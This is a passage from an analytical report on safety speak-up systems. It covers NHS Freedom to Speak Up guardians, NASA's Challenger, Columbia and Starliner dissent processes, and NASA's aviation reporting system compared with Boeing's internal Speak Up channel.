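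In some cases, guardians seem to have brought out new concerns rather than drawn reports away from other channels. A worker at an ambulance trust had told others parts of what turned out to be a sexual assault, but disclosed it fully only to the guardian. At the Royal Wolverhampton trust, 16 volunteer "champions" helped the guardians reach more than 17,000 staff, and one of them brought out previously unnoticed concerns among porters. Both accounts come from the guardians involved, and the National Guardian's Office picked them for its annual report, so they show what the system can do when it works well. The national figures are consistent with guardians drawing reports away from other channels, but they don't show that this happened.

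### One title, many jobs

The main independent evaluation, *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), found that the guardian role differed between trusts. The researchers interviewed 87 guardians by telephone. They then studied four acute hospital trusts and two mental health trusts closely, and carried out a further 116 interviews with people such as decision-makers, national officials and workers who had used a guardian.

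National guidance had been broad, and trusts decided the details themselves. Some guardians worked full-time while others fitted the role around another job, and their budgets and office space varied. Jones and colleagues concluded that the title "guardian" covers several roles, and that it makes little sense to compare guardians' effectiveness without accounting for these differences. The national totals have the same problem because they combine cases from full-time guardians with cases from guardians who have only a few hours for the role.

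Lack of time was the biggest problem. Many guardians could barely keep up with the concerns that came in, so they had little time to look for patterns in them. One described being purely reactive because "there's just no time to think", according to a summary by the research funder NIHR. A senior guardian said that some staff found them too senior to approach, but that junior guardians struggled to get answers from managers. Another guardian received fewer patient safety concerns than expected. Many found the job stressful and doubted that they could stay in it for long.

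So a trust could meet the requirement and still have a channel that hardly worked. Jones and colleagues said guardians should have at least full-time employment, a budget, a workspace and mental health support. They also recommended clear policies on who must respond to a concern and how quickly, which bears directly on the action gap. The people who agreed to be interviewed may have been more favourable to the scheme than most, so it could work less well than the interviews suggest.

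The office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) notes that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. But its *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025) reports that many guardians surveyed that year still lacked enough protected time.

### What senior leaders thought procedure could not do

Between July 2017 and January 2018, when most guardians were new, Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods interviewed 51 senior figures about the drive for openness. Thirty-eight, including eight guardians, worked in healthcare organisations, and the other 13 were policymakers, regulators and people from legal and charitable bodies.

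These leaders found the procedural part manageable: they could appoint a guardian, issue a statement encouraging people to speak up, and tick both off against a plan. They were much less sure how to persuade staff to speak up when those staff remembered what had happened to somebody else. One manager said that a disciplinary case could still affect a team many years later. News of criminal convictions and of blacklisted whistleblowers also undermined a trust's local promises.

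Some thought that parts of the policy made matters worse. The government had introduced a statutory duty of candour, which requires organisations to tell patients about serious harm and apologise for it. Organisations that don't comply can be prosecuted. One leader argued that frightening people does not necessarily make them more open. Another complained that keeping records on each concern was "a distraction from what it's actually about", and that it wasn't always the right moment to ask somebody whether they were happy with how their concern had been handled.

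The leaders also worried about the places they never heard from. One described a small community hospital for older people where there were few complaints and staff did not speak up. The trust was shocked by what it eventually found there. The staff may not have been afraid. Martin and colleagues identify a "normalised incuriosity", in which people stop noticing that anything is wrong, and a guardian can do little when staff have no concerns to raise.

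The leaders put more trust in being seen to act. Some executives walked the wards, and one team carried a small amount of money to buy missing equipment on the spot. A chief executive let staff post uncensored comments on an internal blog. These ideas are sensible, but the study did not measure whether any of them worked, and its volunteers probably came from the keener organisations.

### Closing the National Guardian's Office

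The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026. The decision to close it came from a government-commissioned review of patient safety led by Penny Dash and published in July 2025, which looked at six national bodies in a field it considered cluttered. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract still requires them in 2026/27.

Dash concluded that the office duplicated work that healthcare organisations already did, and that its place inside the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator, made it too distant from the people it was supposed to influence. On this view, making the organisations themselves responsible should raise the profile of staff voice and produce faster responses. The argument has some merit, since only a trust can close its own action gap. But the saving is modest, because the office had a budget of about £1.6 million in its final year, while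 Dash put the cost of the various new safety bodies at £60 million a year or more.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England, the service's national management body, now supports the guardians and hosts their basic training. Trusts handle the rest of the guardians' development, and the regulator checks this during inspections. The public register of guardians has closed, and the office's reviews of particular problems have ended.

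The main objection is to the loss of independence. Patient Safety Learning doubts that NHS England can analyse the staff survey without seeming to be "marking their own homework". It also argues that leaving more to individual trusts works only where they are committed to speaking up, and that inspections are too infrequent to catch those that aren't. Patient Safety Learning reports that experts quoted by the *Health Service Journal* predicted a "chilling effect" on staff. In the *Patient Safety Watch Newsletter*, Jeremy Hunt, who set up many of the affected bodies as health secretary, accepted the need to simplify but reported concern about abolishing the National Guardian.

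The office was never fully independent, however. NHS England and the regulator paid for it, and their senior representatives sat on its board under an independent chair. Staff and guardians have still lost a body outside the management line that they could phone. In NHS England's consultation, some respondents welcomed the extra authority NHS England would bring to supporting guardians, while others worried that guardians would be reluctant to take problems straight to a regulator. The guardians' office had been shut for almost four months when, in October 2026, the government dropped its plan to abolish Healthwatch England, the patients' champion covered by the same review. Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026) reports that the reversal followed an outcry from MPs.

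The closure also means that new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. For 2026/27, NHS England is collecting data only from trusts and from the regional boards that plan and pay for care. About two-thirds of the guardians registered in March 2026 worked elsewhere, so the national total may well fall even if staff speak up as much as before.

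## NASA: Challenger, Columbia and formal dissent

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each. Before each loss, engineers had worried about the part that failed, and NASA had formal safety reviews. A formal review can make a danger look settled, so that staff no longer think they have anything to report. Staff who are still worried may not use their formal right to object, or may be asked for proof they can't provide.

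### How damaged seals became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters and kept the burning gas inside. On 28 January 1986 one joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. A presidential commission found that NASA had known about O-ring damage for years, and that managers had launched despite objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Its report gave the impression that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule.

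Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, set out to study the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts checking three of the most controversial "rule violations" against NASA's procedures and finding that all three actions complied with them. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included a NASA archive of more than 122,000 pages and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

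The same five steps recurred, launch after launch:

1. Engineers found damage to the O-rings after a flight.
2. NASA officially acknowledged a possible danger.
3. Engineers analysed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

When engineers first accepted some damage, they set a numerical standard for how much was tolerable, and the next safe flight made that standard a precedent. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted, although the original design allowed no erosion. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything.

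The damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers changed how they applied the putty that protected the rings, several flights returned undamaged, and the problem seemed solved. Erosion returned in February 1984 and became common. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, hot gas leaked past the first ring in two joints, but such cold seemed unlikely to recur in Florida. That April, a first ring burned through completely and the gas damaged the backup ring. In Vaughan's terms, the early signals were mixed, some later ones looked weak because they had unusual causes, and the rest became routine because they were so common.

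After the April flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, an official status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The booster project manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Members of the commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, so the staff involved saw the waivers as evidence that they had been careful.

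Official language also made warnings less alarming. In a 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joints. But NASA used that word to classify parts by the effects of their failure, and it had classified more than 700 other shuttle parts the same way. To express real worry to one another, engineers and managers spoke of having "a bad day".

Senior officials saw little of the uncertainty. The Flight Readiness Review, NASA's formal check before each launch, had four levels. At the lowest, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts and debate had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls the result "structural secrecy", meaning that everyone knew about the damage, but the organisation's structure obscured how serious it was.

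The same thing could happen at an AI company that releases a model despite an odd test result and then compares the next model with that one instead of with the company's original limit. This is an inference from NASA's experience. If it did happen, staff would probably not use the company's reporting channels, because they would see nothing new to report.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight. Thirty-four people in three places joined a telephone conference to decide how to respond, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in the fraction of a second after ignition. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the joint temperature at the coldest earlier launch.

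The engineers' evidence suggested that cold made the O-rings less safe, but it was inconsistent. Gas had leaked past the O-rings badly at 53°F, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so NASA's managers called the temperature data inconclusive. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit of 53°F softened into a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". That statement, like the vague worries of hospital staff, was hard to defend in a formal discussion.

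Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend launching, and the engineers had no vote. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) stresses that nearly 20 engineers who knew about the O-rings had unanimously opposed the launch.

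Allinson also objects to the standard of proof. The engineers had to show that it was unsafe to fly, which nobody can do with certainty, since even a defective shuttle might come back. Their failure to prove danger did not make the shuttle safe. According to the passage Allinson quotes from Vaughan's book, the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol had changed its position. On this reading, the company had to justify departing from the norm of supporting launches. This explains why the shift could feel natural to the people on the call, but Allinson is right that it doesn't justify the shift. Whoever proposes to put lives at risk should have to show that the risk is acceptable, regardless of which side has changed its mind.

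NASA's own records supported a better argument. The presidential commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. The engineers had looked mainly at the damaged flights, which hid the pattern. If managers had asked them how to find out whether cold mattered, instead of asking for proof that it did, somebody might have made the full comparison that night.

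NASA's middle managers did not tell their superiors about the argument. Allinson concedes that the reporting rules may not have required them to, but senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known. Some engineers also felt they had no standing to push further. One told investigators that they should have done everything in their power to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything".

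### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan concludes that the Challenger disaster was a mistake, and that the people who made it were following the rules. Allinson thinks this excuses them. He finds the word "mistake" too trivial, and he points out that Vaughan's book describes top officials deliberately weakening NASA's internal safety system. NASA had chosen the booster design that ranked lowest of four on engineering, and nobody had told the crew about the O-rings. Allinson thinks the managers had a choice and took a risk they had heard about.

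He also thinks the earlier risk assessments were bad, even if they followed procedure. NASA claimed a safety margin of three on the O-rings because the erosion had gone only a third of the way through. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The beam was never supposed to crack, so there is no safety margin. NASA's management estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman estimated it at 1 in 100 from past performance.

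Vaughan answers charges of "amoral calculation" mainly with evidence about the years before the Challenger launch. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) uses the term only for weighing costs and benefits in a way so tainted by self-interest, money or politics that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. She did not find this in the record. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the charts that called O-ring erosion acceptable. The commission had quoted a 1977 memo by NASA technician Leon Ray as calling the joint design "unacceptable", but the memo said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and Ray later helped to change it.

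She accepts that there was pressure. NASA's budget depended on launching often, and both managers and engineers treated trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as normal. A booster manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because boosters sank if their parachutes failed, and losing them was expensive. On her account, this pressure shaped what people thought was safe, so they rarely felt they were trading safety away.

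Vaughan has the better case for 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers agreed. Allinson's criticism is stronger for the night before the launch, when the managers knew that the engineers objected and could have passed the objection on without breaking a rule.

Protecting whistleblowers and giving them a route around their managers can help when managers are knowingly taking a dangerous risk. These measures help much less when the engineers have come to believe that the damage is acceptable. An anonymous hotline at Thiokol might have been very useful on 27 January 1986, but it might have received almost no reports about O-rings in the years before.

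### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA tried to fix its reviews after Challenger. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, notes that it moved or retired the managers responsible, began tracking all anomalies, and let engineers take part at every level of the Flight Readiness Review. It also set up a safety office at headquarters. But the new office lacked the direct authority over safety work that the commission had called for, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

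Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank since the first flight in 1981, although NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. After that first flight, NASA had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's heat-protection tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, during the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager had cited a contractor's concerns about foam to show how well the programme handled risk. Foam then went through the same process as the O-rings, and the Flight Readiness Review kept approving launches.

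In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers who studied the film thought the damage could be serious and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. They and other staff made three separate requests. The Board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to the text of its report published by Spaceflight Now. According to NASA slides on the episode, the requests went by different routes, and shuttle managers shut down all of them. The refusals confused the engineers on the team assessing the damage, and rumours spread.

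Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer on that team, sent an email four days into the flight to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. According to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, nobody answered. After managers turned down the photographs, Rocha wrote a much stronger email, in which he called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He cited the posters around NASA that urged staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. He later told the Board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

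Rocha had raised the problem informally several times, and many of his colleagues knew what he thought, but he did not go over the heads of the people who had said no. Detert and Edmondson measured, in ordinary companies, the belief that doing so hurts one's career. An open-door policy or a poster can't do much about that belief if the last two answers an employee received were silence and a refusal.

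The Board also found that, as in 1986, engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. This time the demand was circular, because the engineers needed photographs to measure the damage and managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for photographs. Without the photographs, the engineers' analysis was uncertain, and managers treated the uncertainty as a reason not to worry. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

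The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described decisions during the flight as overconfident and often bureaucratic, deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" over the fundamentals of safety. Vaughan joined the Board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*, so the report is not independent confirmation of her theory. The Board's explanation of the foam and the photographs depends partly on her, though the facts about them do not.

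### A formal right to dissent

The Board wanted engineers who could refuse approval and whose budgets did not come from the shuttle programme. NASA founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses for any programme. It also gave certain senior engineers, safety officers and medical officers the role of *technical authority*. They have their own funding and reporting line, and a programme manager needs their agreement on matters such as exceptions to technical requirements.

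NASA's management rules also set out a formal dissent process for individuals. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it while still disagreeing, or can declare a formal dissent if they believe the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send these to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal as far as the head of NASA. According to NASA (2024), managers hear any formal dissents about a decision on bringing a crew home at the agency-level flight readiness review.

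A formal dissent process would have helped in 1986, when the objection stopped at middle management. It is less clear that it would have helped Rocha. Dissenters have to identify themselves and argue in writing that their own managers have got an important decision wrong. They also can't use the process until there is a decision to object to, so staff with an early, uncertain worry still depend on meetings and conversations.

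Evidence on whether the changes affected behaviour is limited and mixed. The most encouraging case came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally objected at the flight readiness review to launching the shuttle Discovery because of the danger from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. The process worked as intended, in that Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he took the risk. But the objectors were two of the most senior people in the agency, so their willingness to object is weak evidence that a junior engineer would do the same.

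Some members of the group that oversaw NASA's return to flight after Columbia were less impressed. In remarks published by SpaceRef, they wrote that much of the workforce "got it", and perhaps always had, but that the shortcomings of leaders and managers had made the return to flight longer, more expensive and more complicated.

### Starliner and the limits of dissent

The process had its most public test in the summer of 2024. On 5 June, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on its first flight with a crew, taking the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a while it could not move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and ground teams recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could safely return in it.

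Officials knew the history and talked about it. Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, said in August that he was very focused on "combating organizational silence" (*Whither Starliner?*, The Space Review, 2024). There were rumours of formal dissents, but officials explained that no decision had been made yet, so there was nothing to dissent from. Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said enough people had voiced concerns to keep a key engineering board from reaching a clear decision (Cowing, *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner*, 2024). On 24 August, NASA decided unanimously to bring Starliner back empty.

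At first this looked like a success for the new system. In its report on 2024, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety watchdog, commended the agency's handling of the mission (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, acknowledged some tension in the room but said he would not describe the debates as heated or as yelling and screaming.

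NASA's own investigation, published on 19 February 2026, is much less flattering. The agency had chartered an independent team a year earlier, and the team's 312-page report draws on 66 interviews about how the organisation worked, with staff from line engineers to senior managers. "There was yelling in meetings," one interviewee said, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Another called it probably the ugliest environment they had been in. Stich may have been describing different meetings, but the contrast with his milder account is a good reason not to rely only on managers' impressions of how freely staff speak.

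*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the report's passage on dissent. Leaders of the commercial crew programme and Boeing consistently signalled that they were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner, which many staff thought premature. The impression that the programme's leaders had already decided produced "organizational silence", which DeLoach had wanted to combat. One interviewee recalled people asking "Why bother?" because one leader was driving in a single direction. Another compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill".

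These remarks are mostly about futility and less about fear. The staff had a formal right to dissent, and the head of safety publicly encouraged them to speak up, but some thought speaking up would make no difference. This is similar to the English health service, where many more staff feel safe raising a concern than expect anyone to act on it.

Even the technical authorities, which NASA had made independent for this purpose, felt that their input was undervalued or ignored. NASA had a formal process for dissent, but most of the arguments took place outside it, and questions that staff raised in ordinary meetings also went unaddressed. The Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* notes reports of managers calling questions "too detailed" or "out of scope", with no mechanism to make sure that somebody dealt with them. The mission's management meetings had no published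 agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided how the crew would return. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes an official who complained that there was no clear path for resolving conflict.

The burden of proof had also shifted again. Some staff felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. In December 2025, Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, said NASA could either set out to prove that Starliner was safe for the crew, or rule it out and plan to use another spacecraft unless engineers learned how to prevent the failures. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports that he thought the second approach was right, but many people involved believed NASA was taking the first. The panel blamed part of the confusion on NASA's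 failure to declare a mishap or "high visibility close call" after docking. Either declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation.

Some of the thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, who now heads NASA, said that the investigations of those flights had often stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then formally accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating behind it. As with the O-rings, formal acceptance made an unresolved problem look resolved. Schedule pressure may have contributed, as the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch date.

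Still, the outcome was different from 1986 and 2003. According to the report, a "governance intervention" secured more data analysis before the final decision, after the technical authorities and other groups outside the programme felt ignored. Engineers got the extra tests they wanted, and NASA did not fly the astronauts home in a capsule it didn't understand. Starliner landed safely without them, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one direction of control. This is probably the best evidence that the structures built after Columbia do some good. However, NASA could also send the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule, an option that shuttle managers never had, and this made it easier to act on the doubts.

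The report is limited as evidence because interviewees were looking back on a mission that had already become an embarrassment, and the excerpts don't show how many people kept quiet or what they would have said. It also describes conditions improving during the mission, after Boeing changed key personnel and leaders recognised that they should have done more to keep the arguments respectful. This suggests that conditions depended as much on the people involved as on the rules on dissent.

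NASA accepted the report as final and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), NASA and Boeing were still working through the report's findings four months later, and the next Starliner flight, which will carry only cargo, could be up to a year away. NASA's summary of the safety panel's latest annual report lists technical authority among the areas behind the agency's biggest challenges.

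## Aviation: confidential near-miss reports and Boeing's internal channels

NASA, whose own engineers have struggled to get their objections heard, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots, cabin crew and mechanics use across the United States. The system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. By contrast, an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing staff distrusted the company's main reporting channel and preferred to avoid it. Both systems promise confidentiality, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both the pilots and Boeing.

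### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, recounts that the United crew reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United then warned all its pilots. The programme had no way to reach pilots at TWA.

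The FAA launched a national reporting programme in May 1975 and promised that reports would be confidential and would not lead to punishment. But the FAA also enforces aviation rules, and it concluded that people would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that could penalise them for their mistakes. In August 1975 it signed an agreement with NASA. NASA says that under this agreement the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports. The agreement came only three months after the launch, so the FAA was probably responding to expected distrust more than to a long record of poor use.

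NASA had no power to regulate or punish pilots. It also had its own reason to accept the role, because the reports would give its researchers data on human error (Reynard, 1992, *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). The system opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's neutrality alone may not have been enough to get the system accepted, though. NASA's paper gives much of the credit to an advisory committee from across the industry, whose members helped develop the programme and then recommended it to their own unions and associations.

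### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, handle a report:

1. Someone files a report online or by post. Some airlines also pass on reports from their own programmes.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to handle it.
3. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, with no identifying details, to an organisation that could fix the problem.
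4. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear something up.
5. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a date stamp, and deletes its own copy of those details.
6. The coded report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA therefore keeps each report confidential at first and later makes it anonymous. It knows who wrote the report long enough to ask questions, which would be difficult with a fully anonymous form, and afterward it has no name to disclose.

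The returned strip is also the reporter's proof of having filed, which matters for the immunity. If the FAA later discovers the mistake, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their certificate as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
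- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver has fairly strict limits. It does not protect a pilot who knowingly breaks a rule or whose mistake ends in an accident. It also covers only the FAA's penalties, so reporters have to rely on confidentiality to protect them from discipline by their airline.

Even so, the waiver gives pilots an unusual reason to report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude benefits from filing a report even if nobody acts on it.

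The system received about 400 reports a month on average when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023. By mid-2025 the average was about 11,000, according to the ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total number of reports at more than 2.3 million. In February 2026, pilots sent 69% of the 8,846 reports and flight attendants 15%, while mechanics and air traffic controllers sent about 3% each. Volume also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

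NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 246 reports. Some alerts lead to simple repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. But NASA can't order fixes, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

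### What the expert panel found at Boeing

Boeing opened its Speak Up portal in 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. Employees could use it to confidentially report concerns about safety, quality or ethics. In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of safety management at makers of large airliners, and the FAA convened an expert panel for the review in March 2023. The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, makes 53 recommendations, most of them to Boeing.

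The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. The Boeing interviewees came from every level, from line workers to a board member. The report describes themes but gives few numbers, so it can't show how common each problem was. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Both are more likely to have made people guarded than critical, so they probably didn't lead the panel to overstate the distrust.

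Boeing had recently introduced a *safety management system*, a company-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that the fixes work. Its written procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The documents were complex and kept changing, and one new edition of the main manual described its changes only as a "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. Employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the system would last, so they had little reason to master it.

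Boeing also had several ways to report a concern, and employees did not understand which one to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous, and Boeing did not consistently tell them the outcome of a report. The company promoted a set of habits called "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw "little or no attention given to Seek or Listen".

In early 2024, nearly five years after Boeing's Speak Up channel opened, most employees with a concern still told their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. It recommended that Boeing document, track and assess safety reports that staff make informally to supervisors.

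This makes sense in a factory, where a remark about one badly fitted part may apply to dozens of aircraft. But it would turn conversations into formal cases, and staff in the three teaching hospitals kept quiet partly because they expected that to happen. Boeing could reduce the risk by having the manager write the record and leave out the employee's name.

The way Boeing investigated reports gave employees reason to fear retaliation. A manager who controlled people's pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report.

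The problem was especially delicate for the more than 1,000 people who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The rules require them to do this work independently of Boeing, but most depend on Boeing for their pay and careers. The company had moved them out of the design teams' chain of command and appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel thought these changes helped, but managers could still retaliate through pay or the rankings used to decide who is furloughed first. Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns, their leaders' behaviour had changed or they had received new assignments they had not asked for.

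Boeing's rule against interfering with people acting for the FAA protected them, but it also seems to have made some ordinary conversations harder. Some interviewees said that people could perceive heated discussions about whether a design met regulations as interference, and that some engineers on both sides had become hesitant to work together on such questions. This is one of the more direct signs in any industry that a formal safeguard can discourage people from raising concerns informally. The panel did not count the lost conversations or compare them with the concerns that the safeguard had brought out, so this is not yet evidence of crowding out. The panel recommended explaining that people acting for the FAA may advise their colleagues without breaking the rule.

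### The door plug and the rise in reports

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug filling an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place had been missing since Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to Michigan Public (2025). Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug and closed it without securing the bolts. Manufacturing Dive reports that they made no record of the removal and that nobody from quality assurance inspected the work. No technician who specialised in these plugs was on duty.

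The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the loss of the door plug on Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It did not attribute the accident to an employee who knew about the missing bolts and kept quiet. If nobody knew, a better hotline would not have prevented the accident. But the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also describes repeated, systemic failures in how Boeing documented the removal of parts, and the FAA's failure to make Boeing address them. Boeing needed to act on a known weakness at least as much as it needed new reports.

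Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) records an increase of more than 500% in Speak Up submissions in January and February 2024, compared with the same months of 2023. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the increase for the whole of 2024 at 220%, and between 2023 and 2025 reporting nearly quadrupled. If Boeing counted the same way throughout, 100 reports in 2023 would correspond to 320 in 2024 and slightly under 400 in 2025, which means growth slowed to less than 25% in 2025.

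Boeing attributes the early surge to its efforts to encourage reporting, and the longer rise to growing trust. Both explanations may be partly true, but the surge also followed an accident that put the company's factories in the news around the world. Employees may then have looked harder for defects or felt more obliged to report them. Since staff had previously preferred to tell their managers, some may have started using Speak Up for concerns that Boeing would have heard about anyway. Boeing's figures do not show how many of the reports contained new information.

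Boeing's changes to the system addressed several of the panel's criticisms. Reports no longer go to the reporter's direct manager. People who file a report can follow its progress on a private dashboard, and employees can see how many reports Boeing receives and what comes of them. These changes address both the fear of reporting and the belief that it is futile. But they probably can't explain the first surge in reports, because Boeing describes them as a response to feedback and the surge began within weeks of the accident.

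Surveys of the Boeing employees who act for the FAA are better evidence because they measure employees' experience directly and don't depend on anyone filing a complaint. An outside company conducts them under FAA oversight. The share of respondents who said they had experienced interference in the previous year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Boeing reports that the improvement from 2022 to 2025 was statistically significant. With a 67% response rate among more than 900 people, 8.9% still means that more than 50 employees felt improper pressure in a single year. Those who did not reply may have had different experiences.

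### What investigators and the regulator did next

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In June 2025 the NTSB found that Boeing had still not fully implemented the safety management system it had begun in 2016, and asked the FAA to convene another independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

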